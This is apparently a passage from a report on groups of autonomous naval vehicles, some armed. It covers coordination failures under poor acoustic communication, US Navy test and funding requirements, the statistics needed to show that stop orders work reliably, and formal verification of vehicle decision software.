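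| Decentralised agreement | Six per round: 216 seconds if agreement takes three rounds | Others bid for its tasks | Nobody is in charge |

*A Comprehensive Review of Bio-Inspired Approaches to Coordination, Communication, and System Architecture* (Ramesh, Mann and Stumpf, 2025) surveys 446 articles and favours decentralised control, because weak and intermittent links make global coordination impractical under water. This is a good argument for vehicles that map a seabed but a weaker one for an armed group, because a commander who wants to inspect or stop the group's plan cannot do so through any single vehicle.

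Some designs combine the approaches. In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024), robots form a chain of command that can rearrange itself. In tests with real robots, the group replaced a member that had failed permanently.

### Telling a dead vehicle from a silent one

In any arrangement, the other vehicles usually have to infer from a vehicle's silence that it has been lost. If half of all messages fail to arrive, at random, there is a one in eight chance that the others will hear nothing from a working vehicle for three given turns in a row. Waiting for ten missed turns cuts the chance of a false alarm to about one in a thousand, but it takes 12 minutes, during which no other vehicle does the missing one's work.

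A vehicle that has partly failed can cause more trouble than one that has failed completely. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes an experiment by Winfield and Nembrini in which one robot worked normally except that its wheels didn't turn. The other robots kept treating it as a member of the swarm, and it held the whole swarm in place. At sea, a stalled vehicle is also an obstacle. During a test in 2025, one American drone boat ran into another that had stopped.

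*Anticipating Degradation* (2025) tested a common argument for swarms, that numbers make a group robust, by simulating groups of 5, 10 and 20 robots with faults in 20 to 60 per cent of them. In open space, a robot with a failed motor often had little effect on the rest. The group coped badly when too few working robots remained, or when others depended on the failed one. Such dependence matters a great deal under water, where one vehicle may be the only relay to the surface.

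### A group that splits in two

Vehicles that drift out of range of each other can form two groups, each of which works normally. *Hastily Formed Knowledge Networks and Distributed Situation Awareness for Collaborative Robotics* (2021) describes robots that elect one member to merge everyone's observations into a shared picture. If the network splits, each part elects its own member to do this. If the links keep breaking and recovering, the robots may keep holding elections.

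Suppose six vehicles are split into two groups of three that can't communicate. One group learns that a contact is a ferry, while the other still has it listed as a warship. The vehicles within each group agree with each other, so no disagreement reveals the problem. In *Riemannian Optimization for Active Mapping with Robot Teams* (2024), robots whose maps had diverged after they lost communication reached full agreement soon after they reconnected, but reconnecting doesn't help if one group has already attacked the ferry.

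Database engineers deal with split networks by requiring a majority to agree, and cooperating vehicles could use the same rule. If an attack needs the agreement of four vehicles out of six, two groups that lose contact with each other cannot both attack, and if they split evenly, neither can. The military drawback is that once three vehicles are lost, the remaining three cannot attack unless someone changes the rule. The rule prevents conflicting decisions, but the majority can still be wrong.

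Vehicles can also try to repair the split. *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Cosimo, Costa and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2011 experiment in Norwegian waters in which underwater vehicles detected a lost link and moved to restore it. An armed vehicle ordered to stay inside a boundary might not be free to move in this way.

### One error that everyone adopts

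Double counting is more dangerous for labels than for positions. Suppose one vehicle's sonar software starts from even odds and calculates a 70 per cent probability that a contact is a warship. Two other vehicles, which have not detected the contact themselves, repeat the report. If the software treats these as three independent observations, the odds rise from 7:3 to 343:27, and the group's confidence rises to 93 per cent.

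Engineers can prevent vehicles from counting the same observation more than once by attaching the original observer's identity to each report. The observation may still be wrong. *Improved Swarm Engineering* (2020) describes a method in which robots vote on whether one of them is behaving abnormally, and reports high accuracy with real robots. Voting helps when several vehicles can observe the same thing, but in poor acoustic conditions only one may be close enough to the contact to assess it.

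Groups that make decisions collectively may still depend on a single source of information. Paine, Bizyaeva and Benjamin (2025), in *Census-Based Population Autonomy For Distributed Robotic Teaming*, had seven small surface vessels protect a larger one on the Charles River in Massachusetts. The seven decided among themselves which should go to meet an intruder, and on all five occasions they sent the vessels with the shortest distance to travel, as a central planner would have done. But the protected vessel broadcast the intruders' positions, and the method assumed that every member received them. An error in that broadcast would therefore have misled all seven.

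### Two vehicles on one task

*Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) compared how task-sharing methods cope with lost messages. In one part of the study, four simulated robots had to divide ten targets among themselves before moving. A plan counted as stable if it put every target on exactly one robot's route, stayed the same for three checks in a row and then held for ten more rounds. When the simulator dropped half the messages, two of the five methods produced a stable plan in all 100 trials. The other three did so in 9, 4 and 3 trials.

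The successful methods rely less on negotiation. In one, every robot computes the whole group's assignment from the same data and keeps its own share, so there are no bids to lose over a bad channel. But the test favoured this method by giving every robot the exact position of every target and every other robot. Under water, two vehicles working from data of different ages can each compute a valid plan and still end up with the same target.

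The rest of the study supports this concern. Once the robots were moving and had to learn from messages which targets were already done, even the two reliable methods averaged about 1.4 and 1.7 repeat visits per ten-target mission across the degraded conditions. The simulated messages took about 0.04 seconds to arrive, so we can infer little from these figures about delays of 10 seconds. Thirteen rounds of checking would also take nearly 16 minutes on the 72-second cycle.

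A repeat visit wastes some of a survey team's battery power. In an armed group, the same error may lead two vehicles to each release a weapon at one ship, and each vehicle's log would show a proper assignment. Lost messages can also leave a task assigned to no vehicle. This is as bad as a duplicate in a survey, but much safer than a duplicate when the task is to release a weapon.

### A cancellation that reaches some of them

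If each of six vehicles has a 90 per cent chance of receiving a cancellation, the chance that all six receive it is only 53 per cent. Sending it three times raises that to 99.4 per cent if the losses are independent. But the losses may well be linked, since a vehicle beneath a layer of water that bends sound away could miss all three messages.

Task-sharing software can make matters worse when an order to cancel an attack reaches only some of the vehicles. Suppose four of six vehicles receive the order and drop their targets. Those targets now appear unclaimed to the other two vehicles, and software designed to cover for lost members will bid for them, which shifts the attack to the vehicles that didn't receive the order.

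To prevent this, a cancellation has to remove the task for the whole group, and every vehicle that receives it has to pass it on. Having more vehicles then helps the cancellation get through. If five members have it and each repeats it once per cycle, the sixth has five chances per cycle to receive it. Even with half of all messages lost at random, it would miss all five only about 3 per cent of the time. Permission that expires unless renewed also suits a group, because any member that misses the renewal is disarmed.

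### Behaviour that nobody specified

A group of robots can break a safety rule through emergent behaviour, which is behaviour that nobody programmed into any one robot. In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied five robots that fetch items in a model cloakroom and were supposed to stay out of a zone in front of the fire exit. A mathematical model, two simulators and five trials with real robots all showed that they entered it. On average, a robot was in the zone for 73 seconds of each 200-second physical trial, compared with 46 seconds in the more detailed simulation.

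This result occurred because the robots wandered at random and had no rule about the exit. Tape on the floor marked the zone for human observers. The researchers suggest adding a radio beacon and changing the robots' design. In a naval group, too, a limit set for the whole group has no effect until someone turns it into a rule that each vehicle can apply.

The gap between simulation and reality is more worrying. The rules allowed only one robot at a time in a buffer area around the zone. Real robots broke this rule for an average of 44 seconds, compared with 11 seconds in simulation. The fourfold difference is rough because there were only five physical trials and ten simulated ones, but a developer relying on the simulator would have underestimated how much the robots crowd together.

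Crowding affected the river vessels too. Each vessel's computer was supposed to choose a course four times a second, but when the vessel had to avoid six or more others at once, the calculation took longer than a quarter of a second on average. Paine and colleagues report that this happened only when the vessels were bunched together at launch and recovery.

### When all six fail together

People often justify using a group of vehicles by saying that the others can make up for a faulty one. The calculation behind this usually assumes that faults are independent, which is wrong for vehicles with the same software.

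Suppose each of six vehicles has a 1 per cent chance of a dangerous fault during a mission. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least one vehicle has a fault is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9 per cent, and the chance that all six do is 0.01⁶, or one in a trillion. If instead a tenth of each vehicle's fault risk comes from shared software that fails on every vehicle at once, the chance that all six fail together is about 0.1 per cent, or 1 in 1,000, which is a billion times higher than if the faults were independent.

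The chance of at least one fault falls slightly, to about 5.4 per cent, because some faults now happen together. A tester who counted only how many missions had a fault would think the group had become slightly safer. Adding vehicles doesn't help, because a group of twenty with the same software would still have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing completely.

The one-tenth share is an illustration, and no navy appears to have published a measured figure. For a pure software error it could be far higher, because identical programs given the same input make the same mistake. Vehicles can also share a target library, a chart, or a surface vessel that supplies all their position fixes. If someone feeds that vessel false satellite signals, every vehicle that relies on it will be wrong in the same direction, and comparing their positions will seem to confirm the false fixes.

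Using different software on different vehicles reduces the risk of common-cause failure less than one might hope. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programs written separately to one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Different software also conflicts with the task-sharing method that coped best with lost messages, because that method relies on every robot making an identical calculation. Designers who want a group to need fewer messages may therefore have to accept a greater risk of common-cause failure.

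Researchers sometimes test shared faults. *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* includes 50 simulated trials in which every robot lost its vision for 30 seconds. A lost sensor is easier to handle than a shared wrong label, which looks like normal operation, because the software can detect that data have stopped arriving.

### What groups have done on real water

In the longest group run described in this literature, eight small surface vessels spent two hours at night on the Charles River, searching for simulated patches of algae and deciding among themselves which should search and which should sample. *A Model for Multi-Agent Autonomy That Uses Opinion Dynamics* (2023) first reported the experiment. The researchers limited the radio range to 160 metres so that no vessel could act as a hub for the whole group. One vessel failed and later rejoined, and the others carried on without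 help from the operators. This is good evidence that decentralised task-sharing can survive the loss of a member, but it comes from a single run, with radio links, on a sheltered river.

Tests under water have been smaller. Cosimo and colleagues, whose institutions include an Italian Navy experimentation centre, used three vehicles off La Spezia, in water about 100 metres deep. In their scheme, a leader measures how the speed of sound changes with depth and tells the others where to go for better reception. Changing depth improved reception at about one kilometre but made little difference at shorter range. Durrant and colleagues, with US Navy funding, also used three vehicles, in Utah lakes and reservoirs. They report more than twenty field operations, but many tested the steering and navigation of individual vehicles. A person could track the group through a fixed acoustic beacon and order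 it to abort.

Larger groups have operated under water without dividing tasks. *Robust Underwater Localization of Buoyancy Driven microFloats Using Acoustic Time-of-Flight Measurements* (2025) describes thirteen floats and five other acoustic nodes that took turns on a synchronised schedule for about an hour in Puget Sound, near Seattle. The test shows that eighteen devices can share a schedule in a strong current, but the floats had little to coordinate because they control only their depth and drift with the water.

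Despite its title, *Boundary Control Behaviors of Multiple Low-cost AUVs Using Acoustic Communication* (2024) used only one vehicle in its open-water experiments, which took place in 2.5 metres of water off Fujairah in the United Arab Emirates. None of these field tests had more than three self-propelled vehicles working together under water, and none was designed to measure how often a group splits, duplicates a task or misses a cancellation.

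## What must a funded experiment show about reliability and control?

A funded experiment must show how often the vehicles break down and how often orders to stop them work, in conditions like those where a navy will use them. One success is weak evidence of either rate. American funders have published demanding requirements for endurance and navigation, but do not appear to have published a figure for how often an order to stop must work.

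### What funders have asked for

In 2018 the Office of Naval Research announced CLAWS, its undersea weapon project. According to Inside Defense, the notice listed autonomy, "autonomy validation" and sensing technology as gaps in the Navy's underwater vehicles.

The stated aim then was only to make large UUVs more autonomous and more likely to survive. The weapon became public two years later, when The Next Web's *The US Navy is developing AI-powered submarines that could kill autonomously* (2020) described budget documents that New Scientist had found. The documents described CLAWS as an "autonomous unmanned undersea weapon system" and listed $26 million for it that year and $23 million for the next. No public evidence shows whether the project has closed the validation gap.

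Another contract from the same office directly covers groups of vehicles. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy researchers tap Draper Lab for enabling technologies in machine autonomy* reports that Draper, a research laboratory in Massachusetts, is to receive $23.7 million over five years to develop software for UUVs. The work includes target recognition and "multi-vehicle collaborative autonomy", and should finish by January 2029. The public description lists fields of work but no results that the software must achieve, which is normal for a research contract but leaves outsiders with no standard to check the work against.

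The public record is fuller for the 2026 competition to supply medium unmanned surface vessels, which can carry containers of sensors, weapons or other equipment. NAVSEA, the command that buys the Navy's ships, called the first stage an "autonomy and vessel performance test" in its solicitation, *Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel (MUSV) Family of Systems (FoS) program* (2026). DefenseScoop's *Navy creating new marketplace for maritime drones* (2026) gives the terms. The Navy published a 46-page test plan listing the behaviours it would test, and scheduled six days of trials in three phases, with both real vessels and simulated data as contacts. A company would receive $10,000 for attending a conference and $15 million for successfully completing all the tests.

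*US Navy selects companies for at-sea MUSV prototype testing* (Barrett, 2026) lists what the Navy wanted from the vessels. They had to travel 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots with a 25-ton load, operate autonomously by day and night, and report their condition to an operator. They also had to be able to stop all radio transmissions on command and keep operating. A vessel in this silent mode may still receive an order to stop, but it can't report its condition or confirm by radio that the order arrived.

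The U.S. Navy chose seven companies in May (U.S. Navy, 2026). In September it ordered ten vessels each from Galliano Marine Services, HII and Saronic, at an average of $40 million per vessel (Naval Today, *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels*, 2026). Three other companies that completed the project received $15 million each. The tests checked, among other things, how well a vessel perceived its surroundings, whether it followed the international rules for preventing collisions, and whether it could complete a long mission. Ceder (2026) reports in *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* that the seventh company, Birdon, also completed the work at sea, but Naval Today does not list it among the companies that received $15 million.

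Congress has separately set a standard for endurance. Defense-Aerospace's *Congress Wants Navy Drone Ships Built With No Crew Option* (2025) quotes the negotiated text of the 2026 defence act, which the armed services committees released shortly before the act became law. The text bars the Navy from awarding a detail design or construction contract for a medium or large USV unless the contract requires an operational demonstration of "not less than 720 continuous hours", or 30 days. Nobody may maintain or repair the key systems during that time, and the Navy can't accept delivery until the demonstration succeeds.

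An older version of this standard, from the 2021 defence act, applied only to engines. An engine system had to run for 720 hours without human intervention or maintenance, and NAVSEA explains that it qualified for the large USV programme only after passing. *Navy completes congressionally mandated USV engine testing on six systems* (Wilson, 2024) reports that six engine systems had passed by December 2024. The title of NAVSEA's announcement, *U.S. Navy Completes Final Testing Milestone for Unmanned Surface Vessel Program* (2024), somewhat overstates the result, since running an engine for a month doesn't test the software that steers the vessel or anyone's ability to stop it.

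A newer proposal addresses lost communications. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill, quoted in Defense One's *House lawmakers want the Navy to deploy drone boats faster*, would require the Navy to certify that the drone boats it buys can function while communications are "denied, degraded, intermittent, or limited", and while positioning and timing signals are degraded or unavailable. For an armed vessel, "function" could mean either continuing an attack after losing contact or making the weapon safe and going home. A certificate that covered both would show that the boat is useful without a link, but not that anyone controls it.

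The same committee's draft would also stop the Navy from taking delivery of USVs until it submits a required document. Defense Daily's *HASC Looks To Restrict USV Deliveries Without Navy CONOPS And Strategy* links that document to the concept of operations, the plan for how the Navy will use the vessels. This would help testers, because they can't reproduce realistic conditions until the Navy has decided what those conditions are.

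### Demonstration, experiment or acceptance test

A demonstration shows that a system worked at least once. An experiment has an uncertain outcome, and people learn something from it whatever the result. In an acceptance test, a buyer compares the system's performance with a threshold to decide whether to accept it.

Congress calls the 720-hour run a demonstration, and the Navy used the same word for the medium-vessel trials. The term can mislead, because both events had pass conditions tied to funding.

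| Programme | What it publicly requires | What kind of event it is |
|---|---|---|
| CLAWS | Better autonomy and sensing, and a way to validate autonomy | Development project with no public test |
| Draper contract | Software for single UUVs and groups | Development contract with no public threshold |
| Engine runs under the 2021 act | 720 hours without intervention or maintenance | Acceptance test of an engine system |
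| Vessel run under the 2026 act | 720 hours without maintenance or repair of key systems | Acceptance test of a vessel's endurance |
| Medium-vessel competition | Success in all the Navy's tests over six days at sea | Acceptance test of a vessel's autonomy and performance |

The Office of Naval Research projects may well include real experiments, but the Navy has not published their predictions or results. The public programmes with clear rules are all acceptance tests of a single vessel or its parts, and none of those rules covers cooperation between vessels.

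An acceptance test also gives a company little reason to look for faults. In the medium-vessel competition, passing was worth nearly $15 million more than failing, not counting any production order. An engineer who noticed the vessel had almost lost track of a ferry would have had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. This does not mean anyone did so. A navy that wants to learn where a system fails should pay for that information separately.

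The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes experimentation as a way to reveal unknowns, not to certify a system or confirm its specification. It recommends testing the system in unusual and hostile conditions as well as normal ones. By this standard, a difficult trial that a vessel fails halfway through may still be a very good experiment if the failure reveals something new.

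### What a month without a failure proves

Suppose a vessel completes the 720-hour run without a failure. Analysts usually interpret this result by assuming a constant failure rate, meaning that the vessel is equally likely to fail in any hour, however long it has been running. If its mean time between failures is *m* hours, its chance of running for *t* hours without a failure is e^(−t/m).

An unreliable vessel can pass by luck, so testers calculate the mean time between failures, *m*, that would give a vessel a 5 per cent chance of running for 720 hours without a failure. Solving e^(−720/m) = 0.05 gives *m* = 720 ÷ ln 20, or about 240 hours. A month without a failure therefore shows, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the mean time between failures is at least about 240 hours, or ten days.

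If 240 hours is the true figure, the vessel's chance of completing another 720-hour mission is about 5 per cent. That matches the earlier figure because it is the same calculation in reverse. It is the worst case that the run can't rule out, not a forecast. The vessel may be far more reliable, but the navy would need more evidence to know.

Further failure-free runs by identical vessels improve the figures as follows:

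| Failure-free runs of 720 hours | Mean time between failures supported at 95% confidence | Chance of completing another 720 hours at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 hours | 5% |
| 3 | 720 hours | 37% |
| 10 | 2,400 hours | 74% |
| 30 | 7,200 hours | 90% |

To support a claim that a vessel has a 90 per cent chance of completing a month-long mission, the Navy would need 29 perfect runs. One vessel would take more than two years to complete them, but 29 vessels of the same design could do so in a month.

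The September orders would provide only limited evidence of this kind, because the 30 vessels come from three builders and a successful month for one design is poor evidence about another. If all ten vessels of one design passed, the lower limit for that design would be 74 per cent. The 2026 act's wording also seems to require one demonstration per contract, not one per vessel. It is not publicly clear whether the rule applies to the September orders, because the Navy placed them through "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside most ordinary procurement rules.

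Assuming a constant failure rate is convenient but often wrong for machinery. New equipment tends to fail early because of manufacturing faults, and old equipment fails because parts wear out. The Navy did 100 hours of pre-testing before one 720-hour generator run, according to NAVSEA. Such pre-testing is sensible, but it can remove early failures that a newly delivered vessel might still have. A 720-hour test can also miss failures from wear. A pump that always wears out at 800 hours will pass the test when new, then fail 80 hours into its second 720-hour mission unless someone replaces it.

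Software doesn't wear out, and whether it fails depends on the conditions it encounters. A navigation program may run for a month in empty ocean, then fail on its first day among fishing boats. Hours at sea are therefore a poor measure of software reliability unless the test includes realistic traffic, weather and interference.

The act's wording also ties success to maintenance. A vessel that fails to stop when ordered on day 12, but needs no repair, seems to satisfy the quoted wording. It is less clear whether restarting a frozen computer remotely counts as a repair. If testers decide it doesn't, a vessel whose computer froze every night could still pass. The 720-hour run is a useful minimum standard for machinery, but it doesn't show that operators can control the vessel.

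### How many times must a stop order work?

Suppose a navy wants to show that an order to stop works at least 99 per cent of the time. If the true rate is exactly 99 per cent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is 0.99ⁿ. Testers need at least 299 trials without a failure to bring this chance down to 5 per cent or less.

For 99.9 per cent, the same calculation gives 2,995 trials. Dividing three by the failure rate the navy will tolerate gives roughly the number of trials needed, so each tenfold cut in that rate requires about ten times as many. If testers take 20 minutes to set up a trial, send the order, observe the result and reset the vehicle, 299 trials take about 100 hours and 2,995 take about 1,000.

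These numbers allow for no failures. If the order fails once, testers can still support the 99 per cent figure, but they need 473 trials in total. They have to choose between these plans before testing starts. A team that plans 299 trials, sees a failure and then continues to 473 has given itself a second chance to pass, so its real confidence is below 95 per cent.

Trials are harder to count when vehicles operate in a group. If testers send one stop order to six vehicles, they get six results, but these are not independent because one patch of noisy water can affect all six. Testers should count the order as one trial, which succeeds only if every vehicle stops. After 299 such trials, the log would contain 1,794 individual results, and a developer might be tempted to report those as 1,794 trials.

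An order can fail either because it does not reach the vehicle or because the vehicle receives it but does not carry it out. Suppose 90 per cent of orders arrive and the vehicle carries out 99.9 per cent of those. The success rate is then about 89.9 per cent, and better vehicle software could raise it only to 90 per cent. Testers should measure the two rates separately so that a navy knows whether to fix the link or the vehicle.

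This arithmetic is a reason to use permissions that expire unless someone renews them. The expiry timer is the part of the system that matters most when communications fail, and because it works without receiving a message, engineers can test it thousands of times in a laboratory at much lower cost. They must still check that the timer makes the weapon safe on the real vehicle, and that the vehicle handles every renewal correctly.

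In the medium-vessel competition, Saronic's vessel Marauder completed more than 140 test scenarios without failure over eight days of continuous operation, according to the company's press release in Seapower Magazine, *Saronic Awarded Production Contract for Marauder Under U.S. Navy's MUSV Marketplace* (2026). If these were 140 independent trials of one ability, they would support a success rate of about 97.9 per cent, which is consistent with failing about one scenario in 47.

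Even this figure is probably too high for any single ability. The scenarios included tracking other vessels, manoeuvring around them, and following them without radar. If 20 of the 140 tested one particular ability, 20 successes would support a success rate of only 86 per cent for it. Saronic does not list obeying an order to stop among the abilities tested, so the result is not evidence about control.

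### Why one calm harbour is not enough

The calculations for stop orders are valid only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Sending 299 stop orders in one calm harbour on one afternoon meets neither condition.

Suppose a stop order fails whenever a warm surface layer bends the sound away from the vehicle, which happens on one day in ten, and works at all other times. Its true success rate is 90 per cent. A team that runs all 299 of its trials on a single day has a 90 per cent chance of missing the layer and recording 299 successes. It will then report, with apparent confidence, that the order works at least 99 per cent of the time.

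In this example, the team needs to test on more days, because more trials on the same day add nothing. To have a 95 per cent chance of meeting the layer at least once, it must test on 29 separate days. For a deep vehicle, it must also find water and a season where such layers occur. A few trials a day for a month would be much more informative than 299 in an afternoon, even if the total were smaller.

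Repeating a test shows even less about software. A program given the same inputs from the same starting state will often produce the same answer, so a thousand repetitions amount to one trial. Small changes in range, noise and timing help only if they cover the differences the vehicle will meet in service.

Marauder's trials have a similar limitation. One hull ran the scenarios back to back, so the scenarios all shared the same sensors, software version and eight days of weather. Saronic presents the unbroken schedule as evidence of real-world capability. It is good evidence of endurance, but trials with several hulls in several seasons would have been better statistically.

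DefenseScoop reports that Navy officials expected a number of companies to use "surrogate boats" to demonstrate their autonomy software before the final vessel was in full production. A test on a surrogate can show that the software plans a safe course, but not that the production vessel's rudder, engines and antennas will carry out the plan for a month. Saronic avoided this problem by using the same type of vessel that the Navy then ordered.

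Testers cannot test every combination of conditions. Three levels each of sea state, traffic, distance and link quality produce 81 combinations. At 299 trials each, testers would need more than 24,000 trials, which would take about 11 months of continuous work at 20 minutes a trial. They have to choose the combinations most likely to cause trouble and use other evidence, such as simulation, for the rest. That choice involves judgment, so the navy should publish its reasons where secrecy allows.

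### Evidence about a system that keeps changing

Engineers normally fix a fault when they find one. If a stop order fails on the 200th trial and they change the software, the first 199 successes apply only to the old version. A strict tester would restart the count at zero, which could make every improvement expensive.

The Department of Defense suggests plotting failures over time on a performance growth curve. Testers might track major and minor failures, incorrect decisions and losses of control, then use the trend to estimate when the system will be good enough. In a common model, total failures grow in proportion to *t*^β, where *t* is the total test time. If β is below 1, failures are becoming rarer.

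Suppose a vessel has 10 failures in its first 1,000 hours, and β is 0.6. It has averaged one failure per 100 hours, but its current mean time between failures, allowing for the improvement, is 1,000 ÷ (0.6 × 10), or about 167 hours. If the trend continues, the mean time between failures will reach 240 hours after about 2,500 hours of testing. But a 90 per cent chance of completing a 720-hour mission requires about 6,800 hours between failures, which would take nearly 11 million hours of testing at this rate, so the Navy would learn early that more fixes would not be enough without a better design.

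Growth curves work best for common faults. Losses of control should be too rare for testers to fit a curve to them. If a group has failed to stop once when ordered in a year of trials, testers can't tell from that whether the problem is getting better. The guidebook warns that an unsuitable model can give unreliable results, and that most models do not account for changes in the environment. A curve from sheltered water may therefore stop applying when the vessel moves to open sea.

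The guidebook also recommends task-based certification, in which officials approve a system only for tasks backed by enough evidence and add more as evidence accumulates. A navy could first certify a UUV to survey a closed area, later to follow a contact, and only then consider any task involving a weapon.

Approving each task separately suits autonomous vehicles better than a single pass or fail, because it limits permission to what the evidence supports. However, officials could start to treat approval for an easy task as evidence for a harder one. A vehicle that obeys a stop order while surveying may respond differently when its software is busy tracking a target and its motors are making more noise. Officials should therefore ask for stop-order trials within each task, and for at least some of them to be repeated after a software change or an increase in the size of the group.

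### What to settle before the first trial

The guidebook says that success criteria in experiments "should be flexible" and that evaluation criteria may change along the way. This is reasonable for exploration, since engineers who don't yet know how a group will behave can't list every important measure. But it conflicts with any claim to 95 per cent confidence. If a team examines 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5 per cent chance of looking good by luck, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will.

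A funder can have both if it separates the work into rounds. Engineers can explore freely in one round and change the criteria when it ends. They then fix the criteria for the next round, collect new data and don't reuse the old results as proof. For that round, the plan should settle the following:

- **Operating conditions.** The plan gives the sea states, depths, traffic, distances, link quality and number of vehicles, along with how many separate days and places the trials will cover. Any claim about reliability or control applies only within those limits.
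- **Failure definitions.** A stop order might fail if any vehicle in the group has not made its weapon safe within 60 seconds. The plan also has to say whether a remote restart counts as a failure, and when testers may discard a trial because their own equipment broke.
- **Stopping rules.** Testers fix the number of trials and the number of failures they will allow, and report every attempt. A vessel with a 5 per cent chance of completing a 720-hour run has a 40 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts, so an announcement of one success means little without the number of failures before it.
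- **Behaviour on lost contact.** The plan states exactly what each vehicle should do after a missed message, after an hour of silence and after a day. Testers then cut the link at times the operators don't expect, sometimes along with satellite positioning, and check what the vehicles do both before and after contact returns.
- **Reporting of near misses.** These might include a vehicle that stopped after 58 of its permitted 60 seconds, or a wrong target label that only the last safety check caught. They happen more often than disasters, so they give testers more data about rare failures. The contract should pay for these reports whether or not the vehicle passes.
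- **Independent scoring.** People whose pay and careers don't depend on the result should classify each trial from the original logs, preferably without knowing which company or software version produced them. The developer can dispute a score, but the report should then include both the original score and the reason for any change.

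## What can be proved about the software before it goes to sea?

Engineers can prove that a vehicle's decision software obeys a rule in every situation their model contains, including ones that sea trials are unlikely to produce. They must first state the rule precisely, and the proof doesn't cover anything they left out of the model, such as a sonar that mistakes a ferry for a warship. Proof is most useful for small, simple parts of an armed vehicle, such as the timer that ends its permission to attack or the logic that handles a stop order.

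### Turning an order into a formula

Before a computer can check an officer's rule such as "never fire outside the area", someone has to decide what the words mean. "Fire" could mean the moment the software sends a release command, or the moment the weapon leaves the vehicle a few seconds later. "The area" is easier to define because engineers already have standard ways to do it. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), an aviation paper, lists polygons with coordinates for each corner, rectangles, and a distance from a point. "Outside" is the hardest to define because it ought to refer to the vehicle's true position, but the software has only an estimate of that.

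With those choices made, the order might become: in every state the system can reach, if the software sends a release command, the estimated position is inside the polygon and permission is still valid. Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with added operators for time. In one common version, AG means "on all paths, always" and AX means "on all paths, at the next step". The order is then:

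AG (release → (inside ∧ permitted))

A vehicle that never fires satisfies this formula perfectly, and so does one whose software freezes at launch. Engineers therefore also need properties that require something to happen, for example that the weapon is safe one step after a stop order arrives:

AG (stop order received → AX weapon safe)

They must also fix how long a step lasts, or "the next step" could mean a second or an hour.

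### Checking every state

A model checker is a program that tests a formula against every reachable state of a simplified model. The engineer describes the system as a set of variables, each with a few possible values, and writes rules for how they change. The program begins at the starting state and repeatedly finds every state that could come next, until there are no new ones. If the formula holds in every state, the engineer has proved it for that model. If it fails in any state, the program returns a counterexample, which is the sequence of steps that led to the failure.

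A toy model shows why model checking is useful. The vehicle is inside or outside its area, the weapon is safe, armed or released, and the software has or hasn't approved a release, which gives 12 combinations. The software checks the position, approves the release and sends the command one step later. The model checker finds a sequence in which the software approves a release while the vehicle is just inside the boundary, the current carries the vehicle across, and the weapon is released outside the area. Testers at sea would see this only if a vehicle happened to cross the boundary during that one step. The engineer can fix the fault by having the software check the position again at the moment of release.

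Niu, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Model Checking for Decision Making System of Long Endurance Unmanned Surface Vehicle*, applied the method to a real design, the C-Enduro, a surveillance USV powered by solar panels, a wind turbine and a diesel generator. Their model had a battery level from 0 to 10, three traffic situations, three fault levels, and a link to shore that was either working or lost. It also had ten behaviours for the vessel and six for the shore station. The traffic, the link and the faults could change at random, so the program also covered cases where they went wrong together. It reached about 209,000 states and checked 14 properties in 0.632 seconds, finding eleven true and three false.

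The researchers judged that the vessel had behaved sensibly in all three counterexamples. One property required it to return to normal speed after avoiding a collision, but in the counterexample it sped up because its battery was full and it was generating more energy than it used. The property held when the researchers reworded it to allow either speed. Another property required the vessel to hold its position when it lost contact, but in the counterexample a collision threatened at the same moment and the vessel dealt with that first. The third counterexample involved a similar conflict between avoiding a collision and following new waypoints from shore.

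The model checker mostly found mistakes in the requirements. This is common and well worth the effort, because a navy would much rather discover ashore that two of its rules conflict when contact is lost. Rewording a property until it passes was reasonable here, but the practice is risky. A team under pressure could weaken a safety rule in the same way, and the final report would list the weaker rule as proved. Reviewers need to see the original wording and every change to it.

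They also need the formulas. The study's English description of one property it reports as true is that the vessel will hold position or go to standby if it loses communication. The collision counterexample contradicts that description if it is taken literally. The two formulas presumably differ, perhaps over whether the change must come at the next step, but the paper prints the formula for only the first of the 14 properties.

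The model also assumes that every sensor is accurate. The vessel detects traffic through AIS, the radio system in which ships broadcast their identity and position. Many small boats don't carry AIS, and warships can switch it off. The collision-avoidance proof therefore covers only ships that are broadcasting AIS.

### Why groups are harder

The number of possible states multiplies with each added vehicle. If each of six vehicles can be healthy, damaged, out of contact or lost, the group has 4⁶, or 4,096, possible combinations. If each vehicle can also be in any of 100 grid squares, there are about four quadrillion. Recording whether each vehicle has received the latest stop order multiplies that number by 64.

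A program checking about 331,000 states a second, the speed in the C-Enduro study, would need some 25,000 years to go through them all. This estimate is crude, because good model checkers handle large sets of states at once and many combinations are unreachable. But the number of states eventually grows too large even for them. The Department of Defense guidebook on testing autonomous systems warns that formal verification can require too much computation to be practical for very large and complex systems.

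Engineers can shrink the problem by treating identical vehicles as interchangeable. If they record only how many vehicles are in each health state, the 4,096 combinations fall to 84. But they then can't write a rule in the model about a particular vehicle, such as the only one that can relay messages to the surface.

For the most important rules, it is better to prove that a single vehicle obeys them whatever the others do. Engineers can model one vehicle and let its incoming messages be anything at all, including false, late or missing ones. If it still never releases a weapon without valid permission, then no vehicle of that design will, however large the group is. This doesn't work for rules about the group as a whole. Whether two vehicles will attack the same ship depends on what both of them do, so engineers still have to check the combinations of their behaviour.

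### Comparing models with real robots

Abeywickrama and colleagues used the cloakroom study, in which five robots strayed in front of a fire exit, to test what they call a corroborative approach. They examined the same rules in a formal model, a simple simulation, a detailed simulation and real robots, then compared the results. They ran the simple simulation 1,000 times, far more often than the detailed one or the real robots. The formal model represented the robots as a population, with counts of how many were searching, picking up or dropping off. The researchers checked about 55 properties of this model.

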